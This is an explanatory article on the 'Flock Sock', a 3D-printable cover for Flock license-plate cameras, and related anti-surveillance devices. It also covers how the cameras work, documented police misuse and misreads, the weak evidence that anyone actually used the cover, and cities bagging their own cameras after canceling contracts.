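# The "Flock Sock" and other 3D-printed covers for blocking Flock license-plate cameras

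## What do Flock cameras do, and why do some people want to block them?

The Flock Sock is a 3D-printable cover designed to slip over the roadside cameras of Flock Safety (Flock), an Atlanta company that sells automated license plate readers (ALPRs). ALPRs photograph passing vehicles, read their plates and store the time and place. A designer who uses the name SquidInk posted the cover in August 2026 on MakerWorld, a site for sharing 3D-printing models. It appeared during a summer of protest against the cameras, when cities were canceling contracts and vandals were cutting cameras down.

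### How the cameras work

A Flock camera is a solar-powered unit on a roadside pole. Unlike a red-light camera, which takes a picture when a driver breaks a rule, it records every vehicle that passes, as the Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network* explains.

The camera sends its image to remote servers, where software reads the characters on the plate. According to a Flock Safety sales brochure, the software also identifies the vehicle's body type, make and color, the state that issued the plate, and features such as decals, bumper stickers and accessories. It can log a vehicle even if the plate is partial, covered or missing. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the resulting "vehicle fingerprint" can include dents. An officer without a plate number can therefore search for, say, a blue Toyota with a certain sticker. Langley told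 a Los Angeles television station that the camera takes only "a static picture of a car". 404 Media's *Flock's CEO Says its ALPRs Don't Do Video* disputes this, since Flock had repeatedly announced that its readers could do video.

A plate read is a stored record of one vehicle passing one camera. Police can search these reads without a warrant to find out where a vehicle has been, and departments that join Flock's national lookup program can search one another's reads from anywhere in the country. The software also compares each new read with a hotlist, a list of wanted plates, and alerts officers when it finds a match. Hotlists include national records of stolen cars and wanted people, missing-person alerts, and departments' own lists. The Roseville Police Department in California says it uses searches more often than alerts.

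*Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) describes several checks on an alert before an officer acts on it. The software gives every read a confidence score and holds back the doubtful ones. It then matches both the plate and the issuing state against the hotlist. Finally, the officer is supposed to look at the plate and confirm it. For years Flock kept reads for 30 days by default, though state law or local policy could set another period. It cut the default to seven days in August 2026.

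### The size of the network

Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* reported in August 2026 that Flock has, by its own count, over 120,000 cameras in the United States. The company also says more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology, according to Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*. Both figures are uncertain, because Flock officials gave The Texas Tribune a figure of about 7,000 agencies, and the 120,000 in that report covered cameras "and other surveillance products". Businesses and homeowner associations can also have the cameras, often with less oversight, according to Capelouto (2026), in *Flock tightens guardrails*.

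DeFlock, a volunteer project that maps ALPRs and organizes opposition to them, counts more than 130,000 on American streets. The count includes all manufacturers but relies on crowdsourced sightings, so subtracting Flock's total from it would not give the number of rival cameras. Tech Brew's *Flock’s CEO admits to an abuse problem* reports that the cameras collect roughly 20 billion plate scans a month.

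### What the cameras do for police

Supporters of the cameras point to crimes in which the car is the only clue. Miguel Rodriguez, the police chief of Laredo, made this argument to The Texas Tribune about catalytic converter thefts, which are quick and seldom have witnesses. He chairs a state agency that has spent at least $30 million on Flock cameras. The agency says that in 2025 police ran 62,000 searches of plate-reader data and cleared about 1,660 converter thefts as a result, or one for every 37 searches. The agency was reporting on its own spending, and its figures don't show how many of those thefts detectives would have cleared without the plate-reader data.

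The same doubt applies to Flock's national totals. The company told Axios that it aided about a million police investigations in 2025 and helped find about 10,000 missing people. Langley writes that the network detected more than 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars in July 2026. He also describes the million investigations as crimes that Flock helped solve, which is a larger claim.

Individual cases are easier to check. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that police used the cameras in the search for a suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University. Police also used them to find a former police officer from North Carolina who, authorities said, had threatened a mass shooting at a festival in Louisiana. A grand jury later declined to charge him. Anderson mentions a recent preliminary study suggesting that the cameras can deter car theft,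 but does not name it. That is weak support for a network of this size, although few critics deny that the cameras sometimes help.

### Misuse by officers

In summer 2026, a scandal arose over police officers who searched for people they knew. In early August, The Washington Post reported that at least 50 officers faced charges or accusations of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes such as stalking. Tech Brew notes that 46 of them had used Flock. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, faces 100 felony counts over more than 10,000 alleged searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

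That case comes from the fullest public list, the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). The Institute for Justice is not a neutral source. It is a public-interest law firm that represents residents suing Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, over their plate readers. Its staff compile the list from media reports and public records, link a source for each entry, and invite readers to submit missing cases. The list had 197 incidents in early September 2026 and 279 later that autumn.

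The firm sorts incidents into stalking, other use outside law enforcement, error, and "other misuse". It counts each officer separately, so five officers suspended in one Georgia county make five incidents. It includes both allegations and proven cases, as well as incidents involving other makers' cameras, such as readers in Bangor, Maine, that kept data longer than state law allows. A single entry may cover thousands of searches or one deputy who looked himself up. The total is best read as a count of reported cases, and it grew over the autumn partly because more departments and newspapers had started looking for misuse.

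The list probably misses a lot. Officers must usually give a reason for a search, but the reasons can be worthless. In the Norfolk lawsuit, the Institute for Justice found that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed.

Other complaints concern searches that a police department did authorize. Because agencies share data, outside officers may have searched a city's cameras for immigration enforcement even if the city wants no part in it. Flock had also run pilot programs with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations. It paused the pilots and conceded in its *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025) that it had "communicated poorly" about them and had built no separate permissions for federal users.

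A Texas sheriff's office caused even more anger when it searched 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who may have ended her own pregnancy. The sheriff defended the search as a welfare check. Langley has told police that 404 Media's report on the search was "entirely false", but 404 Media stands by it.

### What Flock's chief executive admitted

Langley used to treat police conduct as outside his responsibility. In a December 2025 CNN interview carried by KVIA, he said of people who do not trust the police, "I'm not going to help people get over that." By the end of July 2026, he was telling a car journalist that "the abuse is a problem" (Feder, 2026, *Flock’s CEO Admits Police Abuse ‘Is a Problem.’ Then Defends His Company*). He added that the level was "incredibly low" compared with a million solved cases.

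Langley went further on August 13, 2026, the day Flock announced tighter controls on searches. His written statement calls abuse of the technology "at any level" unacceptable and acknowledges that reviews of abnormal searches had recently been associated with the arrests of several officers. He apologized in interviews, which CBS News' *Flock CEO apologizes for cases where surveillance technology was abused* (2026) reported. McGraw Hill's *Flock CEO Apologizes for Cases Where Surveillance Technology Abused* (2026) quotes the apology at length. Langley had listened to an interview with one of the women. "I apologize," he said. "It kills me that she went through that." Asked whether he had taken responsibility soon enough, he said "we could have done more earlier".

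The only specific mistake he named was Flock's decision to let departments choose whether officers must enter a case code before searching. He said in The Verge's *Flock CEO* that "we got this one wrong". He predicted that more officers would lose their jobs and face arrest.

Langley qualified his admission, telling CBS, "I don't think that Flock created police abuse," and claiming that Flock was the first company to build tools to find it. In July he had credited Flock's system with flagging all the cases then in the news, which is only partly right. In the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, most of the cases came to light because victims complained, and only a few began with an internal investigation. Reporters found others by reading search logs that cities had made public. Many of the entries from summer 2026 do mention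 an audit, which fits with Flock's release that April of a tool to flag unusual searches. In October Langley said that Flock had never dropped a police customer over abuse (Constantin, 2026, *Flock's CEO says it has never dropped a police customer over abuse*).

### Errors and wrongful stops

Drivers can also be harmed when every officer follows the rules. In February 2026 a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread an SUV's plate, and police held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back. The Institute for Justice (2026) found at least 27 such cases since 2018 in media reports and court records.

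The most quoted figure on accuracy comes from Roseville, where Flock sent police 1,427 alerts in 2023 and 2024 for vehicles that were supposedly stolen or linked to a felony. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* reports, from records that Business Insider obtained, that the department's own analysis found the software had misread the plate in 71% of those alerts. The headline overstates the finding, because 71% is a share of alerts and is weak evidence of how often the cameras misread plates in general. Very few passing cars are on a hotlist, so even rare mistakes can outnumber the true matches. In a hypothetical example, if the software scans a million cars, correctly flags 100 as wanted and wrongly flags 250 others, it is wrong about one car in 4,000, but 71% of its alerts are false.

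The share of false alerts still matters to an innocent driver, because an alert sends the police. Flock's spokeswoman partly blamed an unusual camera set-up that Roseville had requested. The city's police still use the system and cite its value in solving crimes, according to Carscoops (2026). Langley gives a very different figure, fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts. That figure counts only errors that somebody reports, and an officer who sees that a plate does not match may drive on without filing a report. Roseville's analysts examined the alerts themselves, so their evidence is better, though it covers only one city and an earlier period.

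Reading plates more accurately would not prevent every wrongful stop, because the hotlist can be wrong. Joel Feder, the journalist Langley spoke to in July, was driving a borrowed Range Rover when Minnesota police boxed it in with four cars, after following it on Flock cameras for days. Feder wrote in The Drive that this happened because the Los Angeles sheriff's department had mistakenly entered a partial plate in a national database. A review of the Los Angeles police department's plate readers found 161 alerts in two months of 2025 in which the plate matched but the car was not stolen. Often the owner had already recovered the car, but nobody had removed its plate from the list, 404 Media reports.

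### From objection to obstruction

Some opponents would object to the cameras even if no officer ever misused them and no alert was ever wrong. They hold that a record of everyone's movements that police can search without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Robert Frommer, an attorney at the Institute for Justice, told Rankin and Lauer that judges should decide who may search, and he dismissed Flock's new controls as "window dressing". Tighter rules on searching would not address these opponents' main complaint, so the obvious remedy for them is to stop the camera from recording.

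Most of them have pursued that through local government. By late August 2026, at least 100 cities had deactivated cameras or canceled contracts with Flock or similar companies, by DeFlock's count. Anderson reports that others have vandalized Flock cameras in at least 36 states, sawing them down, shooting at them or covering them in paint. Some opponents use gentler methods. In Crystal, Minnesota, a resident named Brady O'Rourke goes out a few times a week and uses a roof rake to hold a sign in front of a Flock camera. "I don't want to pay to be surveilled," he told Anderson. By early August, Tech Brew had listed 3D-printed objects and trash bags among the things protesters had used to block a camera's view.

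## What is the Flock Sock, and what similar devices were shared?

The Flock Sock is a removable, rigid plastic shell that users slide over a Flock camera with a pole or broomstick. SquidInk published it as a digital model that people can download and 3D-print themselves, so SquidInk doesn't have to make the covers or go near a camera. The design was online by August 14, 2026, when TechRadar's *‘I’m sorry the system has failed you’* reported that readers could print one.

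### The sunburn joke and the claims behind it

In the MakerWorld listing, which Jalopnik's *3D-Printed Flock Sock Covers Flock Cameras* quotes at length, SquidInk presents the Sock as a way to shield a camera from "the harmful radiation of the sun". SquidInk writes that the city has spent good tax money on the cameras and residents have given up only a little privacy, so the least residents can do is save "these valuable civil servants from getting a bad sunburn".

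The technology press did not believe the Sock was just a sunshade. TechRadar wrote about disabling cameras, and Tom's Hardware's *3D-printing enthusiast creates ‘Flock Sock’ to blind controversial cameras, shares design* stated the real purpose in its headline. Jalopnik suspected that even the name SquidInk was a hint, presumably because a squid squirts ink to hide from an attacker. SquidInk also shows that the sunshade description is a joke by recommending the Sock over ramming a camera with a car or taking a chainsaw to it.

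SquidInk's more serious claims are that the Sock goes on "in seconds" and does no damage, because it is "100% non-permanent" and "pops off instantly" at no cost. SquidInk says this avoids "some of the troublesome labels that Uncle Sam might stick to you". It does not name the labels, but they are probably vandalism and destruction of property. The word "some" is a sensible hedge, because laws in many places can apply even when nothing is damaged.

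All three claims come from the product's own designer, and Jalopnik repeats them without having tried a Sock. The claim about speed is believable for somebody already standing under the camera with a finished cover, but it doesn't include printing time.

The no-damage claim is weaker. Jalopnik reports SquidInk's warning that one common printing plastic may soften in the sun and take on the shape of the camera, which might make the cover harder to remove cleanly. The promise that removal costs "exactly $0" also leaves out labor, since somebody has to notice the cover, travel to the pole and take it down. Jalopnik treats this as no more than an annoyance for a city employee, which may be fair for a single camera but less so for dozens.

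### What the $20.99 buys

Jalopnik writes that a Sock in "a carbon fiber pattern" costs $20.99, which sounds like the price of a finished cover. The article later says that SquidInk created "a printer file", and it does not reconcile the two statements.

The other coverage supports the second one. TechRadar told readers to print a Sock themselves, and Tom's Hardware described SquidInk as sharing a design. MakerWorld, which belongs to the 3D-printer maker Bambu Lab, also usually works this way. For example, its listing for *Ring Stick Up Cam*, a sleeve for a home security camera, offers a file to open in Bambu Lab's software and shows no price.

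The $20.99 may instead be the price of a printing accessory. Bambu Lab makes a plate that a 3D printer builds objects on, with a texture that gives them a carbon-fiber look. 3DJake's product page, *Bambu Lab 3D Effect Plate Carbon Fibre, A1, P1-Series, X1-Series*, listed it at $20.85 before tax and delivery. The two prices differ by 14 cents, and a textured plate would explain why Jalopnik attached the price to a pattern. If so, the $20.99 buys a reusable plate unrelated to Flock, and a buyer would still need a printer, plastic and the file.

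This explanation is a guess based on a similar price at a different shop, and nothing connects the plate to SquidInk's listing. SquidInk may have charged for the file or for a finished cover, so Jalopnik's price does not show that anyone sold a finished Flock Sock. The difference matters because a court might treat shipping finished covers to customers differently from publishing a drawing.

### The trouble with bags, paint and foam

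Tom's Hardware describes the Sock as an answer to the drawbacks of two cruder methods. The first is to put a black trash bag over the camera. This doesn't damage the camera, but the person has to reach high enough to pull the bag over it and secure it, which can be dangerous without proper equipment. The second is to spray paint or insulating foam onto the lens, which can damage the camera and so can get the person into more serious trouble.

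SquidInk tried to design a cover that was as harmless as the bag but could be placed without climbing. A pole lifts the cover to the camera, where the rigid shell rests under its own weight and needs no fastening.

A garbage bag costs a few cents, is sold in any supermarket, and needs no printer. Hughes (2026), in *Flock Cameras Are Being Covered With Garbage Bags*, reports that some cities that had canceled their Flock contracts could not take the cameras down themselves, so they covered them with bags. A bag over a camera is therefore not proof of a protest. A Flock Sock would be a clearer sign of one, since no city is known to have used it.

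The sign that Brady O'Rourke holds up on a roof rake in Minnesota, which Anderson described, avoids most of these problems because it touches nothing and leaves nothing behind. But it blocks the camera only while he stands there, whereas a bag or a Sock stays in place after the person leaves.

### Go Flock Yourself

An earlier printable design, Go Flock Yourself (GFY), solves the problem of height in another way. It attaches to a household pole and leaves an ordinary grocery bag over a camera. Its designer had shared it by mid-July 2026 and, like SquidInk, wanted to obscure cameras without damaging them.

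GFY's 3D-printed part is a tool that comes back down with the pole, leaving only a bag on the camera, while the Sock's printed part is the cover itself. A bag fits cameras of many shapes, and GFY's designer describes the tool as suitable for "spy cameras" in general. SquidInk shaped the Sock around Flock's camera, so it could stop fitting if Flock changed the housing.

The two designers also protect themselves differently. GFY comes with a disclaimer that people should use it only on property they have a right to touch. Its designer gives the example of a homeowner who wants to swim naked in the pool and does not trust a cloud company with the security camera footage. The designer adds that users are responsible for how they use it.

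Given the pun on Flock in GFY's name, probably few people wanted it for their own swimming pools. Read literally, though, the disclaimer requires the user to have permission, which rules out the use the name suggests, because a protester normally has no right to touch a city's camera. SquidInk relies instead on the cover doing no damage. Its sunburn joke is openly about cameras that "your city" bought, and Jalopnik mentions no warning about permission in the listing.

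### Other printed covers

The Sock and GFY are the only printable Flock camera covers known by name. Tech Brew's early August list of protest methods mentioned 3D-printed objects but did not identify any. These objects may have been GFY, the Sock, or unpublished homemade designs.

Printed sleeves for other cameras are ordinary household items. The designer of one for the Ring camera advertises that it slips on and comes off without permanent changes, much as SquidInk does for the Flock Sock. The Ring sleeve makes the camera less conspicuous in a living room but leaves it working, while the Flock Sock, though described like a harmless accessory, blocks the camera. Police in Oviedo, Florida, have also used 3D printing, putting up printed decoy cameras to catch vandals, according to Wieland (2026) in *Why A Florida Police Department Set Up Decoy Flock Cameras*.

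### Devices that hide the car instead

Other inventors leave the camera alone and put devices on cars to change what it captures. By August 2026, people were testing "everything from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns", according to *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026). A cover affects one camera and every driver who passes it, while a device on a car, if it works, protects only that car but does so at every camera on the route.

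The simplest of these devices hide the license plate. In October 2026, a YouTuber called Studio Hotrods showed a plate cover made of smart glass, which can switch between clear and opaque. *YouTuber Invents Device That Hides License Plates From Flock Cameras* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the cover obscures the plate only while the car is passing a Flock camera. *YouTuber Invents Device That Makes License Plates Disappear When Passing Flock Cameras* (Charles, 2026) warns that it raises serious legal questions. The obvious one is whether a driver may hide a plate at all, even briefly.

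Chapados (2026), in *This new tech defeats license plate cameras 'ethically and legally'*, reported in June on another inventor's proposal, Scarecrow. The inventor claims it would let drivers evade plate readers without breaking any law, and considers the camera systems "fundamentally immoral".

Even a perfect plate cover would leave the rest of the car visible, and Flock's software can log a vehicle without its plate. Schneier on Security's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (2026) pointed out this problem in July.

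A patterned car wrap goes further and is meant to keep the camera from detecting the car at all. *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) reported in August that Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity expert, had spent a year and run 31 million tests on a system called noRecognition. The system uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error by computer, to generate patterns that defeat cameras' object-detection software.

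The car channel Donut Media then tested the patterns on a Toyota Yaris, as Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* described in September. With no wrap, the camera's software detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said the camera saves a photo only when confidence is at least 75%, so the team had to get it below that. Wrapping the body was not enough, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. According to Carscoops, this is because the system also detects details such as the wheels and the car's heat.

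The camera kept triggering until the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. The test shows that the idea can work on one car under favorable conditions, but few people could use that car for everyday driving. Carscoops called it "wildly impractical" and said any person who saw the Yaris could pick it out of a million cars.

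## How did the design spread, and is there evidence that people used it?

News of the Flock Sock spread from a MakerWorld listing to three technology and car websites in about a week. There is much less evidence that anyone used it. No news outlet is known to have confirmed that anyone put one on a camera, and nobody has published how many people downloaded or printed it.

### From the listing to the press

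The exact day SquidInk posted the design is uncertain, but the main dates are these:

- By mid-July 2026, Go Flock Yourself, the tool that leaves a grocery bag over a camera, had reached Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run discussion forums.
- On August 14, TechRadar mentioned the Flock Sock in an article about Flock's new rules. This is the earliest dated report of it.
- Around August 15, a Lemmy user posted the text of SquidInk's listing.
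- On August 16, Tom's Hardware gave the Sock an article of its own.
- On August 22, Jalopnik followed with a humorous piece built around SquidInk's sunburn joke.
- On September 5, Wieland brought up the Sock at the end of a Jalopnik story about police decoys.
- On December 1, a later printed device made the news, a paint-spraying drone that Tyson (2026), in *Enthusiast creates 3D-printed FPV drone for sabotaging Flock cameras*, described.

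Much of the publicity was due to timing. Flock had announced its tighter controls on August 13, and reporters could use the Sock as a lighter detail alongside Langley's apology. TechRadar's article had two headlines, one about "activists" sharing Flock Socks and the other crediting "3D printing enthusiasts". SquidInk is the only designer anyone has named, although both plurals suggest a trend.

The reports are also not all independent. TechRadar and Tom's Hardware belong to the same publisher, Future, and Jalopnik credited the idea for its August article to "other media". Editors were probably picking up a story they had seen elsewhere, and nothing suggests that several reporters separately noticed Socks on their local cameras.

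Hoarder Sam, the drone enthusiast who made the December drone, makes much the same joke, presenting it as a repair vehicle that touches up a scratch on the camera's mount and "accidentally" paints over the lens. The Sock was supposed to improve on crude methods such as paint, so the drone is little evidence that SquidInk's gentler approach had caught on.

### Downloads and prints

The listing was live when Jalopnik covered it on August 22, and Wieland still described it as a published design two weeks later. No later report mentions whether it stayed up or MakerWorld removed it. None of the coverage includes download or print counts.

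If MakerWorld did remove the listing, its public download and print counts probably disappeared too. In *Deleted over a Mattel trademark claim. Appeal denied. Nobody says which word*, a post on the forum of MakerWorld's owner, Bambu Lab, a designer complained that the site had deleted a model's page and its print count. The designer also said that their models usually had about two-thirds as many prints as downloads. That is one person's estimate for unrelated objects, but it shows that download and print counts can differ.

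Some people who printed a Flock Sock may never have put it on a camera, either because they only liked the joke or because they lost their nerve. MakerWorld's figures could also be too low, since they would leave out anyone who got a copy elsewhere or designed their own cover. One Lemmy user who avoids MakerWorld described doing this with other models, searching two rival sites first and designing the object from scratch if neither had it.

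### The search for a Sock on a camera

Tech Brew came closest to reporting use, with a passing reference to 3D-printed objects, but that was published before the first dated mention of the Sock.

There is much better evidence that people block cameras with signs. Brown (2026), in *Flock cameras are getting mobbed*, reported in late July on a Florida man who sits in a lawn chair and holds a piece of cardboard on a pole in front of a camera. Brady O'Rourke, the Minnesotan with the roof rake, told Anderson that he got the idea from a man in Florida who had used a pool skimmer. O'Rourke's case includes a name, a street, a photograph, and an account of where he got the idea, none of which anyone has produced for the Flock Sock.

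Sign-holders want to be seen, though, while someone who covers a city's camera may not. A city worker who removes a Sock might have no damage to report and no reason to call a newspaper. A photograph of a covered camera would be evidence of use only if it showed the printed shell, because cities also cover cameras with bags.

The best-known lists of attacks on cameras don't mention printed covers, but this is weak evidence that nobody used them. FOX 4's *Map*, which lists incidents in nine states, stops in mid-August, when the Sock had barely appeared, and Anderson's article came out only a week after TechRadar's. Neither list mentions trash bags, even though Tom's Hardware says people often put them over cameras, so both could easily have left out a newer kind of cover too.

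A few people may well have tried a Sock, given how many cameras there are and how much anger they have caused. Widespread use is less likely, because a rigid plastic shell on a streetlight looks odd and local stations were covering camera vandalism closely that summer. If many had been in use, a station would probably have filmed one by autumn.

### How common is interference of any kind?

Anderson's NPR article gives the broadest count, with vandalism in at least 36 states, based on NPR's review of local news reports. Flock says it has cameras in 49 states, according to FOX 4, so vandalism has been reported in roughly three-quarters of the states with Flock cameras. Besides the sawing, shooting and painting, Anderson mentions people who stole cameras, drove cars into them or covered them in stickers.

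The incidents on FOX 4's list vary. In Idaho, a man allegedly drove his truck into one camera outside a Lowe's, then crossed the parking lot and hit another. Police in Tennessee accused a congressional candidate of shooting four cameras. In Southold, New York, vandals splashed paint on cameras and unplugged wires. The case most like covering a camera comes from Apache Junction, Arizona, where a man used the bed of his work truck to tilt a camera toward the sky. Police arrested him, though he says he did not damage the camera itself.

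A count of states shows how widely the vandalism has spread but not how much of it there is. A state with one spray-painted lens counts the same as Minnesota, where thieves cut down all eight of Winona's cameras in a few days. The count also depends on someone noticing the damage and telling the police, and on a reporter covering it. In Winona, officers found the severed poles only after the cameras had shown no activity for some time. Since police can be slow to notice even missing cameras, some shorter interruptions probably never reach the news.

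Vandals claim to have disabled many more cameras than reported cases show, but their claims are hard to check. The Washington Examiner's *Leftist vandals bent on destroying Flock cameras that pose ‘danger for radicals’* cites an anonymous post by a group claiming to have disabled more than 75 Flock cameras in the San Francisco Bay Area in a single month. The group had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Even if the claim is true, it would not raise NPR's total, which counts California only once, and 75 cameras are about 0.06% of Flock's 120,000.

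### Covering or smashing

Some people who dislike the cameras doubt that covers are worth the trouble. When Go Flock Yourself appeared on Lemmy, a skeptic sarcastically replied that Flock would be "SO OWNED" if it lost a couple of hours of footage. The skeptic argued that a protester would spend half an hour on something a worker would undo in seconds. The skeptic added that the protester would leave behind a rubber band that might carry DNA, and could still face the same vandalism charge as someone who smashed the camera.

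The skeptic left out the worker's trip to the pole, but the point about evidence is harder to answer. It also applies to the Sock, because a cover works only if the person leaves it behind. A sign-holder like O'Rourke takes his sign home but stands in full view of the street.

Another user replied that the tool was meant for people who would otherwise do nothing, not for those willing to smash cameras, so the real choice was "cover vs. ignore". On this view, a cover can be less effective than a saw and still be worthwhile if enough cautious people use it, but there is no sign yet that many have.

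Forum users also disagreed about how hard police would investigate a covered camera. Some pointed out that big-city detectives often don't take fingerprints after a burglary, so they would hardly run a full investigation over a grocery bag on a camera. Others expected police to treat interference with surveillance as a special case. Neither side gave an example involving a cover, though police were watching anti-Flock posts that summer.

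### Distrust of MakerWorld

Some of the hostility toward the Flock Sock on Lemmy was about MakerWorld's owner, the Chinese company Bambu Lab, rather than cameras. One commenter urged people to boycott MakerWorld, accusing Bambu Lab of collecting users' personal details and designs on servers in China, where the government could access them, and of letting MakerWorld's users copy one another's work. The comment had 41 upvotes and 5 downvotes.

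The commenter also said that Bambu Lab had threatened to sue a hobbyist who found a way around its control of customers' printers. The comment links to a statement on that dispute from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends open-source software, but it cites no document for the claims about data, so those remain accusations. Even so, a privacy protest might have trouble spreading through MakerWorld because some of the people most worried about tracking do not trust the site.

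A second user objected that MakerWorld requires an account to download anything and that many of its models cost money. If SquidInk's model was one of the paid ones, that would explain Jalopnik's $20.99 figure more simply than a printing plate does.

### DeFlock's position

DeFlock is the largest organized opponent of the cameras, but its founder, Will Freeman, said in 404 Media's *The Government Is Monitoring Anti Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* that the project has "never called for disabling cameras or covering license plates". He was objecting to police bulletins that he said claimed otherwise. But at least one bulletin, from Florida, describes DeFlock's week of protests and separately attributes calls to destroy cameras to "other online groups and individuals".

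Freeman's statement fits what the project has said since before the Sock existed. In February 2025, his lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, answered a legal threat sent on Flock's behalf. Their letter, EFF (2025), describes DeFlock as a grassroots project that aims to "shine a light" on plate readers and raise awareness of their threat to privacy. In August 2026, the organizers told NPR that more than 25,000 people had registered for the week of protests and education sessions. Some of them may not have attended, but the figure is still far better evidence of public participation than any available for the Sock.

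Freeman speaks only for the DeFlock project, but other people use the name too. O'Rourke's camera-blocking sign advertises a website called Deflock Crystal, and Hoarder Sam calls his paint-spraying machine the DeFlock drone. "Deflock" has become a slogan, so its appearance on a device does not show that Freeman's project was involved. In his statement, Freeman said only that DeFlock had not asked people to cover cameras, and he did not condemn those who do.

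### Posts that influencers made up

The popularity of anti-Flock posts is a poor guide to what people are doing offline. 404 Media's *The Rise of Anti-Flock Influencers Who Make Things Up for Clout* reports that Noah Orion, a country musician and former *American Idol* contestant, began posting about Flock in early summer 2026. He promoted stickers that insulted Flock and remarked that their size was a "coincidental" match for the camera's lens. The sticker in his mock-up was AI-generated and showed a camera that Flock does not make.

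In July Orion posted a fake cease-and-desist letter that he said came from Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley. The post drew 73,000 likes and millions of views, and he shared the letter 16 more times. He also said he was starting a bail fund in case he went to jail. Flock said it knew of at least two such forgeries, and Haley told 404 Media that "of course they are fake". Orion did not answer the reporter's questions. He gained more than 30,000 followers in a month.

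The forgery was believable partly because Flock had sent real legal threats to its critics, including the one that Freeman's lawyers answered. Benn Jordan, a YouTuber who has exposed security flaws in Flock's cameras, was furious and told the forgers to "stop making this fight even harder than it already is", because he expected Flock to use their letters to discredit genuine research.

404 Media, which has published much of the critical reporting on Flock, judged most anti-Flock posts "at least directionally correct", even when they exaggerated or got technical details wrong. No one has accused SquidInk of inventing anything. But if millions of people could view a letter that Flock never sent, a popular video of a Sock on a camera would need a location and a second witness to count as evidence.

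## Does covering a camera stop it, and for how long?

A cover can block a camera's view of the road until somebody removes it, but it does not switch the camera off or erase anything already recorded. The best evidence comes from cities that covered their own cameras while they waited for Flock to remove them. In Evanston, Illinois, that wait lasted months. No comparable record exists for covers placed by protesters, and nobody has published a test of the Flock Sock.

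### Evanston's cameras came back

Evanston ended its contract in August 2025 over privacy concerns. Flock removed the cameras and then put them back up without the city's permission. The city sent a cease-and-desist letter and covered the cameras in plastic. *Ohio city workers are covering automated license plate readers with trash bags* (Rogelberg, 2026) links the covering to an announcement by the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, who had said that Flock broke state law by letting Customs and Border Protection use cameras in Illinois.

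On September 24, a local reporter saw a camera on Emerson Street covered in black plastic taped to its pole, according to the Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal*. City spokesperson Cynthia Vargas confirmed the covering the next day. The city covered the cameras to make sure they weren't photographing plates, according to the Chicago Tribune's *After Evanston fires Flock, it reinstalls license-plate reader, so Evanston covers them*.

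Jalopnik's *Unsure With How To Cancel Service, City Officials Are Covering Flock Cameras* reports that the city had reason to worry, because the RoundTable later found new data in Flock's public figures dated after the original removal. Business Insider (2026) reports that Flock took down the last two cameras in March 2026, more than five months after the city covered the cameras, and only after the RoundTable asked why they were still there.

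### What the Verona emails revealed

Verona, Wisconsin, had only three cameras, but its case is the best documented because reporters obtained the city's emails. The Common Council voted in November 2025 not to renew the contract, which lapsed in December. Residents had complained about the risk of abuse. *This Wisconsin City Ditched AI Surveillance Cameras* (Sabino, 2026) reports that access logs also showed nearly 3,200 Border Patrol searches that included Verona's cameras, although the police chief had said his department had turned off federal sharing.

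The police asked Flock several times to collect the cameras. Mayor Luke Diaz told Sabino that Flock's sales team was meanwhile contacting the city about a new contract.

404 Media's *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment’* covers the emails. Flock told city employees not to take the cameras down themselves, and a Flock employee was unsure whether the company could disable them remotely. Flock also issued a work order to maintain the cameras instead of removing them. In one email, someone asked whether a crew could "secure black plastic bags (or something else) over the cameras".

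Diaz had the city of Verona cover its Flock cameras with bags in January 2026. He said staff had read the contract and felt most comfortable with covering the cameras (Holmes, 2026, *Verona has waited months for Flock cameras to come down*). According to Diaz, Flock agreed to remove them only once the bags were up. The city expected removal to begin on February 4, and Flock eventually took down all three cameras.

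Flock told 404 Media that the mix-up happened because Verona had declined to renew its contract rather than canceling it mid-term. That could explain one mistaken work order, but it is a poor explanation for months of unanswered requests.

Flock also insists the cameras were not operating after the contract ended, while Diaz said he was "100% certain" that they were. Neither has published records that would settle the dispute. The employee's uncertainty about disabling the cameras doesn't prove they were recording, but it explains why the city would not take Flock's word for it.

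### Dayton and Pflugerville covered cameras they had turned off

In May 2026, police in Dayton, Ohio, stopped using Flock's data after finding more than 7,000 immigration-related searches by outside agencies, which city policy prohibited. Deputy City Manager Joe Parlette told the city commission that police and public works staff would bag the cameras until they could be removed. Workers covered all 72 of the city's fixed cameras.

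Reports conflict on whether the bags blocked anything. Rogelberg writes that the city told a local newspaper the cameras had been inactive since the suspension and the bags were there to reassure residents. But 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags* reports that police were unsure whether the cameras were still active, and that the city did not seem to know whether it could remove them.

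Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rogelberg that many cities were in a "contractual trap", having signed large contracts without realizing that they had no legal or technical way to make Flock shut the cameras down. Flock told Rogelberg that customers "own and control their data", which is different from controlling the cameras.

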